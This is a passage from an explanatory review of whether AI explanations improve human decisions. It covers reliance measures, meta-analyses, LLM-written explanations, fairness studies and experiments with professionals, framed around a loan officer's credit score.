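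The most common claim is that explanations help people catch errors. A score of 31 percent gives the loan officer nothing to examine except the number. If an explanation cites a debt that the applicant has already repaid, the officer has a reason to set the score aside. In a medical example from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung, which should make the doctor suspicious.

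Explanations might also help people calibrate their reliance, knowing when to follow the system and when to trust their own judgment. Experienced photographers do this when they leave a camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where it often fails. An officer who has read hundreds of explanations, none of which mentioned future income, could learn to be wary of scores for people about to change jobs, even without finding a mistake in any one explanation.

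A third benefit could be learning. Miller (2017) surveys research from philosophy and the social sciences in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and considers learning the primary function of explanation. People want to know why something happened so that they can predict and control similar events. A new officer might learn from the system that debts close to a credit limit are a warning sign, and remember this when the system is down.

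Some people reject good advice because they distrust software, and an explanation might change their minds by pointing out something they had missed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that showing explanations when a person's trust is low should make them reject good advice less often, without an equal increase in how often they accept bad advice. This should also work better than showing explanations all the time.

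Finally, explanations may help people justify decisions and contest them. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good but doesn't have to describe how it was made. A bank could give sensible reasons for refusing a loan even if those reasons had no effect on the applicant's score. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know the reasons that did affect the score.

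| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People catch errors | They override more wrong advice than people who see the advice alone, and still follow right advice | They override no more wrong advice, or less |
| People calibrate their reliance | The gap between how often they follow right advice and wrong advice widens | They follow more of both, or less of both, and the gap stays the same or shrinks |
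| People learn the task | Once the system is off, they decide better than people who had seen only its advice | Both groups do equally well without the system |
| People accept good advice they would have rejected | They follow more right advice, with a smaller increase for wrong advice | Both increase equally |
| People justify and contest decisions | Applicants find real mistakes and get them corrected | Applicants get reasons that are false or that they cannot act on |

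Applicants who know the reasons for a decision can contest it and get some mistakes corrected, even if officers make as many mistakes as before. Many people would also say that the bank owes the applicant a reason even if the refusal is right and she can do nothing about it, and measuring officers' accuracy couldn't show that view to be wrong.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy barely moves

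The claims about errors, calibration and good advice all concern which advice people follow. With only two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, anyone who overrides wrong advice ends up with the right answer. This makes it easy to calculate how accurate the person and the AI are as a team:

team accuracy = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

Here *p* is the AI's accuracy, *x* is the share of its correct advice that people follow, and *y* is the share of its wrong advice that they override. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) breaks down decision accuracy in the same way.

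Suppose the bank's system gives the right advice for 75 percent of applications. Without explanations, officers follow 90 percent of the right advice and override 40 percent of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 94 percent of the right advice but override only 30 percent of the wrong advice.

| Out of 1,000 applications | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow right advice | 675 | 705 |
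| Officers override right advice | 75 | 45 |
| Officers override wrong advice | 100 | 75 |
| Officers follow wrong advice | 150 | 175 |
| **Officers agree with the system** | **825** | **880** |
| **Officers decide correctly** | **775** | **780** |

Agreement with the system rises by 5.5 percentage points, but accuracy rises by only half a point, from 77.5 to 78 percent. The officers also become worse at telling right advice from wrong, which a bank would miss if it looked only at accuracy. Without explanations, they followed 90 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong advice, a gap of 30 points. With explanations, the gap is 24 points. Accuracy still rises because the system is usually right, so agreeing with it more often leads to more correct decisions. If the system were right only 60 percent of the time, the same change in behavior would lower accuracy from 70 to 68.4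 percent.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 240 people who judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate, but did so by making them follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

Many researchers aim for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone. To beat the AI, people have to override its wrong advice more often than its right advice. The officers with explanations override wrong advice 75 times and right advice 45 times, so they get 78 percent of decisions right, compared with the system's 75 percent. This is complementary performance if they would get 70 percent right on their own, but if they would get 80 percent right, the bank would do better without the system.

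Complementary performance becomes harder to achieve as AI improves. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI is 90 percent accurate, a person who follows less than 80 percent of its advice cannot beat it, however well they choose what to override. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. In those cases, an explanation could improve accuracy simply by persuading people to agree with everything the AI advised, and removing the people would improve accuracy further. Fok and Weld doubt that people provide meaningful oversight under such conditions, but accept that bringing people up to the AI's level may be worthwhile where regulations require a human decision.

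### Two measures of appropriate reliance

If an officer agrees with the system, the officer may not have relied on it at all, because the officer might have made the same decision alone. For this reason, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record what people decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. They leave out the cases where a person's first answer already matches the advice, and calculate two rates from the others:

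- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to right advice after getting the answer wrong themselves.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own right answer when the advice is wrong.

Suppose that on 20 applications an officer's first decision is wrong and the system's advice is right, and the officer switches to the advice on 8 of them. The officer's relative AI reliance is 40 percent. On another 10 applications, the officer's first decision is right and the advice is wrong, and the officer keeps that decision on 7, so the officer's relative self-reliance is 70 percent. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach 100 percent on both measures, because some of an AI's errors are random and nobody can learn to spot them.

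An explanation can improve one of these rates and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw feature attributions, but were less likely to keep their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. A single reliance score could have hidden this.

The method requires people to decide before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in many real jobs don't work this way, and that those who have committed to an answer may stick to it. If the bank's officers normally see the score as soon as they open a file, an experiment that hides it at first may not show how they behave at work.

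Both rates also judge reliance by how each case turned out, which Fok and Weld object to. Suppose a system advises a loan officer to approve two applicants with identical records, and one repays but the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the officer was right to follow the advice for the first applicant and wrong to follow it for the second, even though nothing in the records distinguished them. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the officer follows the system when it is likely to do better than the officer would.

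That is fairer to the officer, but someone then has to estimate how well each of them is likely to do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. This distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell when to follow it. Researchers have not settled on one approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three different views of what appropriate reliance is.

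### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

Asking officers whether they trust the system takes much less work than recording two decisions for every file, but their answers may not show how much they rely on it. For example, time pressure or low self-confidence can lead people to follow advice they don't trust.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 38.9 percent of cases if it highlighted the words that had influenced it, compared with 29.6 percent without highlighting. Their average trust was almost the same, at 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without, so a survey of trust alone would not have shown the change in behavior.

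Asking people how much they rely on the AI is not much better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they did so. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, so a bank that wanted high scores on such a survey might discourage its most careful officers.

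### Answering the question a person has

Researchers have several theories about when explanations should work. Miller's theory starts from how people explain things to each other. People rarely want to know everything that caused an event. They usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected. Miller calls this expected alternative the foil. If someone asks why a program labeled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning the number of eyes or wings.

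An officer might ask why the applicant's risk is 31 percent rather than the average of 12 percent, or why it is higher than her brother's when they earn the same. Her three late payments help explain why her risk is above average, but not why it is higher than her brother's if he also has three. A standard attribution chart compares her with the average, so it would be a poor answer to the question about her brother.

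Miller also finds that people select one or two causes from the many they could mention, and are more satisfied by causes than by statistics. Good explainers consider what the listener already believes. A system that lists every cause therefore leaves most of the explaining to the user.

People often don't mention the foil, so the system has to ask for it or guess. Philosophers disagree about whether all causal explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* cites Ruben, who doubts that they are and thinks that traditional theories could account for them even if they were. A designer can probably ignore this dispute if people find contrastive explanations easier to use.

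An explanation that people find natural may be just as convincing when the advice is wrong, which is a more serious problem for decision support. Miller recognizes that persuasion and understanding are different goals, and that a less accurate explanation could sometimes win more trust. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes that systems help people assess their own hypotheses instead of recommending a decision and defending it. An officer inclined to approve the loan would see the evidence for and against approval. Miller accepts that recommendations may still work best in some cases, such as when an organization makes decisions at scale.

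### Matching the explanation to the task

Haag applies cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991, to explanations. According to this theory, people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. Otherwise they have to convert it in their heads, which takes effort and can lead to mistakes. A counterfactual about late payments suits an officer advising the applicant on how to qualify next year. It is less suited to judging her risk today, because the officer has to work backwards from a change that hasn't happened.

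If the theory is right, the best type of explanation should depend on the task. Haag found that explanation type alone made no significant difference across studies. This is consistent with the theory, but also with explanation type not mattering at all. To test the theory, researchers have to say in advance which explanation fits which task. Otherwise they can attribute any disappointing result to a poor fit.

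### Making the advice easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's advice. In their main example, a person has to say whether a maze has a path to the exit, and the AI answers yes and draws one. Following the line is much quicker than searching the maze. If the line goes through a wall, the person knows that the AI's path is wrong, though there may be another one. Fok and Weld compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

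They expect that a line covering 90 percent of the path would also help, because it would leave little to search. But if the person has to say which of three exits is closest, the explanation would have to show the shortest path to each. A path to only the exit that the AI recommends would help little, because the person would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two.

Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check, because an AI can give a plausible reason for wrong advice. For example, it may point to late payments when advising against a loan to someone who would repay it. The AI can also give a bad reason for correct advice. An officer who notices the bad reason may reject the advice by mistake, or may have to assess the application from scratch, in which case the advice saves no time.

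On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An explanation is useful if it lets someone confirm the answer, even if it is unfaithful, and a faithful list of thousands of weights doesn't do that. This seems to contradict Rudin's insistence on faithful explanations, but the difference is partly one of aims. Rudin also wants people to find and fix faults in the model, and Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations may help with that.

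Research on human groups supports Fok and Weld's argument. When a group works on a mathematical puzzle, one member with the right answer may be enough for the group to solve it, because that person can demonstrate the answer to the others. Fok and Weld put loan decisions among the tasks that may have no demonstrable answer. A loan officer can check whether an applicant made three late payments, but nobody can check in advance whether she will default.

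Fok and Weld surveyed earlier results and found that explanations clearly produced complementary performance only where they let people verify the AI's answer. But Fok and Weld classified these explanations after the results were known, so experiments designed to test the theory are better evidence.

### Deciding whether checking is worth the effort

Even if officers can check the advice, they may not bother. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is a strategic choice, although researchers often attribute it to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and they weigh the effort of each option against its benefits. For example, people rarely accept an automatically suggested reply when writing an important email to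 their boss.

Suppose one score in four is wrong and a careful check catches half of the wrong ones. An officer then has to check eight applications, on average, to catch one mistake. If each check takes four minutes, that is 32 minutes per mistake caught. An explanation that shortened the check to one minute would cut this to eight minutes, and more officers would probably think checking was worthwhile.

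Vasconcelos and colleagues derived several predictions from this account and tested them in maze experiments. Explanations should reduce overreliance more when the task is hard, because they save more effort, and when they are easy to understand. Overreliance should also fall when people gain more from being right. The account could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. For example, estimating the calories in a meal from a photograph takes about as much effort as adding up the calories of the ingredients that an AI lists, so people have little reason to use the list.

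This account and Fok and Weld's have much in common, since an explanation that makes advice easier to verify also reduces the effort of checking it. But their predictions could differ if the bank paid its officers a bonus for every wrong score they caught. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account implies that the officers would study the explanations more closely and follow wrong advice less often. Under Fok and Weld's, studying an attribution chart more closely would help little, because the chart doesn't contain what officers need to verify the prediction.

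## Do explanations make people's decisions more accurate?

If an explanation makes advice easier to check, people who see the explanation should make fewer mistakes than people who get the same advice alone. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, but a single experiment usually has too few participants to detect a small benefit. A meta-analysis addresses this by pooling many experiments and giving more weight to more precise results.

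### The average effect

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles and compared the share of correct decisions among people who had no support, an AI's advice, or advice with an explanation. About 4,600 people took part in the comparison between explained advice and no support, and about 7,700 in the comparison between explained advice and advice alone. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of explanations, because the whole benefit in the first could come from the advice.

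The tasks differed in difficulty, so Haag converted the results to a common scale, the standardized mean difference:

(average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. A result of 1 would mean explanations raised the average by one standard deviation.

| Explained advice compared with | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
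|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Advice alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Advice alone, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Advice alone, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Advice alone, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

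Among the 240 people who judged used-car prices for Mishra and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. With that spread, advice with explanations would raise accuracy by about 6 points over no support, but by only about 1 point over advice alone, or ten more correct decisions per 1,000. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person with only the advice about 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if explanations had no effect.

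This conversion is rough because each person judged only 16 cars, so luck alone spreads people's scores by about 12 points. In a longer test, luck would matter less, and the same one-point gain would be a larger standardized difference. Still, the upper end of the confidence interval for all studies is 0.16, or just under 2 points on this scale, so a large average benefit is unlikely.

The true gain may be smaller than one point. Haag rated the studies with a standard tool for randomized trials, which covers flaws such as unclear assignment of people to groups, removing participants afterwards and reporting results selectively. In the 17 studies at low risk of bias, the average gain from explanations was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. The four studies at high risk reported a much larger gain. Without those four, the overall average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

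No type of explanation is clearly better than the others. Only feature attributions have a significant benefit on their own, but the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance. There is also too little evidence to call counterfactuals useless, since their interval includes a gain of 0.21.

An average can hide large differences between experiments, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. To measure it, Haag added up the squared distance of each result from the average, scaled by that result's own margin of error. For the 68 comparisons between explained advice and advice alone, the total was 133.5. If explanations had the same true effect everywhere, chance would produce a total of about 67. The share of the variation that chance does not account for is therefore

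*I*² = (133.5 − 67) / 133.5 = 50 percent

The share is 86 percent for the comparison with no support. When Haag removed the five most unusual results from the comparison with advice alone, the share fell from 50 to 15 percent, but the average hardly changed. So a few results account for most of the disagreement, and explanations seem to have had a similarly small effect in the rest.

Two experiments in Haag's review had very different results. Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to identify species of wild bees. Photographs of similar bees made them more accurate, especially on difficult images, but also made them too ready to accept the AI's answer. Bauer and colleagues asked people to decide whether to invest in borrowers. Feature attributions changed how much weight people gave to each detail about a borrower and sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions, so they did worse than people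 who saw only the predictions. Fok and Weld's theory would predict this contrast, because a person can compare two bees but can't check today whether a borrower will repay, though two experiments picked after the fact are only weak support for it.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Haag's result is in line with earlier work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that explainable AI improved people's performance, but found no effect of explanations compared with the AI's predictions alone. It covered only nine articles, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.09.

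Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) addressed the broader question in their title, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, by collecting 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (effect size −0.23), so the teams did not achieve complementary performance.

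Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference. They suggest that researchers put less effort into both and study how to divide the work between people and AI. Their evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's, though. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and these may also differ in their tasks and participants.

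Who was better at the task mattered much more. The team beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73 percent of the time both at recognizing fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People got 55 percent of the reviews right alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They got 81 percent of the birds right alone and 90 percent with the AI.

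Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, loan officers who predict defaults less accurately than the bank's system will tend to make its results worse by overruling it. An explanation would help only if it made them better at choosing which scores to overrule.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for, read and analyze experiments with generative AI, such as language models. By late October 2026, the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

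Vaccaro and colleagues found that the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.002). This doesn't contradict Haag, because the comparison is with people who had no AI. The AIs that gave explanations may also have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, which makes false positives more likely.

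### Why explanations add so little

Explanations may fail to help because people ignore them or have too much else to read. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had people predict either a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Seeing an AI's predictions made people more accurate, but adding the rules behind each prediction did not improve their accuracy further or change how often they followed the predictions. According to Haag, the researchers thought information overload might be the reason.

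In other experiments, explanations changed people's decisions but hardly improved them. Bansal and colleagues used beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions, and chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants so that each side had something to contribute. Teams of people and AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This answers the objection that explanations look useless only when the AI is so much better than people that they have nothing to add.

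Agreeing with an AI more often can also do harm. In an experiment by Carton and colleagues that Haag includes, people judged whether online comments were toxic. They did slightly worse with an AI than without one, and highlighting the words behind the AI's judgment led them to miss more toxic comments. Carton and colleagues thought the highlighting made people engage less with the comments.

#### Readable models

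Rudin argues for readable models partly in the hope that users who can follow a model will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by varying how many inputs a model used and whether people could see its workings. They measured how well people could predict the model's output, how far people departed from its advice, and whether they noticed its errors.

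People who could see how the model reached a prediction were sometimes less likely to notice a large error. Mishra and colleagues describe them as concentrating on the model's reasoning instead of the case in front of them. An officer adding up the points on a scorecard could similarly confirm the total but miss something unusual about the applicant that the card doesn't cover.

This counts against using readable models to catch errors during a decision, but not against inspecting a model before anyone uses it, which is how researchers found the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. They had time, medical knowledge and a reason to look for faults. There is also much less evidence on readable models than on post-hoc explanations, which most studies in Haag's review used.

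#### Explanations by language models

Language models can write explanations that are easier to read than a chart of attributions, so they might work better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 320 people. Half predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw predictions by GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the task and the instructions. For each task, one group saw only the predictions. The other groups also read neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations, which appeared word by word to make people less likely to skip them.

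Each person made 20 decisions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support (*p* = 0.44), although people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with no explanation. The extremely persuasive texts did not increase agreement as much, perhaps because readers found them overdone. They also slowed people down, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

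Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones, so they had some sense of when the AI was mistaken. People who also saw explanations followed both kinds more often, and the increase was sometimes larger for the wrong ones. This would explain why agreeing more often with a mostly accurate AI did not improve people's decisions. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy.

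About 30 percent of people given a bare prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23 percent of those given persuasive texts, but this difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its texts with some from newer models and do not expect newer models to change the pattern much.

#### A gain without better detection

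The results of Mishra and colleagues' car experiment are more favorable to explanations. Participants saw a used car's photographs, specifications and asking price, and judged whether the price was reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave its own verdict. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on only the photographs or only the specifications, and half of all participants got written explanations. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right about exactly 75 percent of them.

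| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% correct | 63.9% correct |
| Overall verdict and the two separate verdicts | 63.1% correct | 66.9% correct |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. Mishra and colleagues call this share "appropriate reliance", but the gain came almost entirely from people following correct advice more often. People accepted correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with explanations and 69.9 percent without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

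As in the example of the 1,000 loan applications, following the AI's advice more often makes people's decisions more accurate only because the AI is usually right. An experimenter can therefore make explanations look more useful by picking a more accurate AI, whatever the explanations contain.

All four groups in the car experiment also did worse than the AI alone, which was right 75 percent of the time. People overrode its verdict on 30.5 percent of cars, and they replaced a right verdict with a wrong one more than twice as often as they corrected a wrong one.

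The separate verdicts show how easily extra information can persuade people. When the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict, participants who could see the agreement overrode wrong advice 25.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those who could not. When the two verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed. Participants could not have known this, and outside the experiment agreement might well be a useful sign. But both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share the same mistake.

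#### Opposite effects that cancel out

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, offer a possible reason why the total effect is so small. They gave 200 people an AI's advice on a price task, with or without feature attributions, and counted how often people abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But it was also associated with more confidence in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the result, both of which were associated with more mistakes.

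An attribution chart could help or hurt a loan officer's judgment. It might draw the officer's attention to a debt that the applicant has already repaid, or it might give the impression that the system accounts for everything relevant and that a bad loan would be the system's fault. If both reactions are common, the bank could see almost no change in accuracy even though its officers paid attention to the charts.

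Matschak and colleagues controlled only who saw explanations and merely measured trust and the sense of responsibility, so they can't be sure either one caused the mistakes. For example, people inclined to defer to software might both trust it more and follow it more. The researchers found no comparable effects when the AI was right and people were wrong.

### Do explanations make decisions fairer?

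Even if explanations do not improve accuracy, they might help people notice that a system treats some groups unfairly. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment led by Maria De-Arteaga at the University of Texas at Austin. An AI predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override it. The explanations highlighted words relevant to the job for some participants and words related to gender for others.

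Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words concerned gender than when they concerned the job. Those who saw gender-related words evidently suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than the other group's. Those who saw job-related words often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias. Neither type of explanation made people more accurate than having no explanation, and according to De-Arteaga, their decisions were no fairer either.

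That assumption is risky because a model can discriminate without using gender directly. If a bank's model penalizes part-time work and more women than men work part-time, an attribution chart will show "hours worked" as a factor, which the officer may find reasonable. The chart would be faithful to the model, but the officer would need figures for many applicants to see the effect on women.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal et al., 2023) studied how explanations affect loan decisions made with a biased AI. The bias came either from a protected characteristic, such as gender, or from a proxy that correlates with one, such as the applicant's university. Participants used the AI's predictions to decide whether to approve loans, and some also saw which factors had influenced the predictions. Haag reports that explanations generally improved participants'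 performance but also brought their decisions closer to the model's biases, which a bank that tested only for accuracy would miss.

These explanations described single predictions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) instead showed people a chart of how biased the AI was overall and which inputs contributed to the bias. Forty-eight members of the public decided whether to grant parole without an AI, with an AI, and with both an AI and the chart, in varying order. The researchers calculated the gap in each person's accuracy between male and female candidates and between Black and white candidates. The gaps were smallest with the chart, and the researchers concluded that it had made decisions fairer.

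A simpler explanation for the gaps is chance. Each person made 8 decisions without the AI, 16 with it and 32 with the chart, and small samples can produce large gaps. Someone who judges four men and four women can easily get three of the men right and two of the women, a gap of 25 percentage points, without any bias. The last row of the table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce for a person who is right 60 percent of the time regardless of a candidate's sex or race.

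| Average gap in accuracy, in percentage points | No AI | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Expected from chance alone | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink in much the same way as chance gaps would. Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but these figures suggest they did. They also found that decisions to deny parole were more often right with the chart, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent. Since both the AI's advice and the charts were artificial, the experiment could not show whether people can use a real measure of a real model's bias. Showing people such a measure is still a reasonable idea,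 and a fair test would give every group the same number of decisions.

### How far the results apply to a loan officer

Most participants in these experiments had no training in the task and little time to learn it. In the car experiment, the typical person judged 16 cars and answered several questionnaires in 17 minutes. Most of Marusich and colleagues' participants finished within 20 minutes. An officer who uses a system for years might learn from its explanations which kinds of applicant it misjudges, or might soon stop reading them. Short experiments can't show which would happen. Haag also had to leave out experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so the pooled results provide little evidence about whether explanations help people learn.

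The participants also had little to lose by deciding badly. Mishra and colleagues paid everyone a fixed £2.50, and Marusich and colleagues paid a fixed $5. If people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, these participants had little reason to study an explanation closely. A loan officer who has to answer for bad loans has more reason to do so, but also has more files to get through.

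In many of these experiments, the AI was also better at the task than the participants, so they could improve their decisions by following it more often, even if they couldn't tell when it was wrong. But experienced officers might be more accurate than the bank's system on some applications, such as those from self-employed people. An explanation that only made officers agree with the system more often would make their decisions on those applications worse.

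Perhaps the most important difference is what people knew. The car buyers saw the same photographs and specifications as the AI, and the people who predicted students' results saw the same table of facts, so they had nothing to add except general knowledge. The loan officer, however, has heard that the applicant starts a better job next month, which the system has no field for. An explanation might help the officer work out how much that should change the 31 percent, but an experiment can't test this if the person and the AI have the same information.

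## Do explanations help professionals in their own work?

Most people in those experiments had never done the task before. An experienced doctor or factory inspector might see at once that an explanation makes no sense, or might learn from one that would mean nothing to a beginner. But many studies of professionals don't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice it comes with. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, but mixed results for explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice, so any explanation that made them agree more often would have looked helpful.

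### Explanations that show where to look

The most favorable evidence comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Professionals inspected images with an AI that scored each image from 0 to 100, and a score under 90 suggested a problem. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that colored the parts of the image the AI flagged as suspicious.

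In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. They had about ten seconds per image. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejected and the share of good boards that the worker approved. Someone who approved every board would be right 86 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent.

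Workers who saw only the score reached 88.6 percent, and workers who also saw heatmaps reached 96.3 percent. The workers with heatmaps were better both at following right scores (98.6 percent, against 93.5 percent) and at overruling wrong ones (96.9 percent, against 86.4 percent), as appropriate reliance requires. They spent no longer on each board. Mishra and colleagues' car buyers, by comparison, had improved only at following right advice.

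In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest x-rays, 7 of which had them. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 percent with the AI's score alone to 83.8 percent. Both groups found 90.4 percent of the lesions, so the whole gain came from correctly clearing more healthy patients. These figures imply that the radiologists cleared about 68 percent of the healthy x-rays with the score alone and 77 percent with heatmaps, or about four fewer false alarms each. That would spare patients unnecessary scans. But the radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8 percent of the AI's wrong scores, compared with 57.7 percent for those without. They did better because they followed the AI more often when it was right, as in most of the experiments with the public.

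Neither experiment is strong evidence of how well people catch the AI's errors, because the AI made so few. Its accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about 5 of the 200 circuit boards and 5 of the 50 x-rays. The workers' 96.9 percent and the radiologists' 50.8 percent each depend on five images, and five others might have been much easier or harder to judge. Senoner and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI, so the experiments can't show whether either kind of AI help was better than none.

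The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction. Adding the heatmap raised it only to 88.5 percent, and this second increase was not significant. The study is one of eight that the review rated as having a low risk of bias, about one in six of those it assessed.

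#### When the model itself has a fault

The factory AI had learned its task properly but made occasional mistakes. A model can also learn the wrong thing, as the pneumonia model did with asthma, and explanations are supposed to help people notice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) built biased models to test whether explanations do this. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.

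The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest x-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a biased model made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

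| Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

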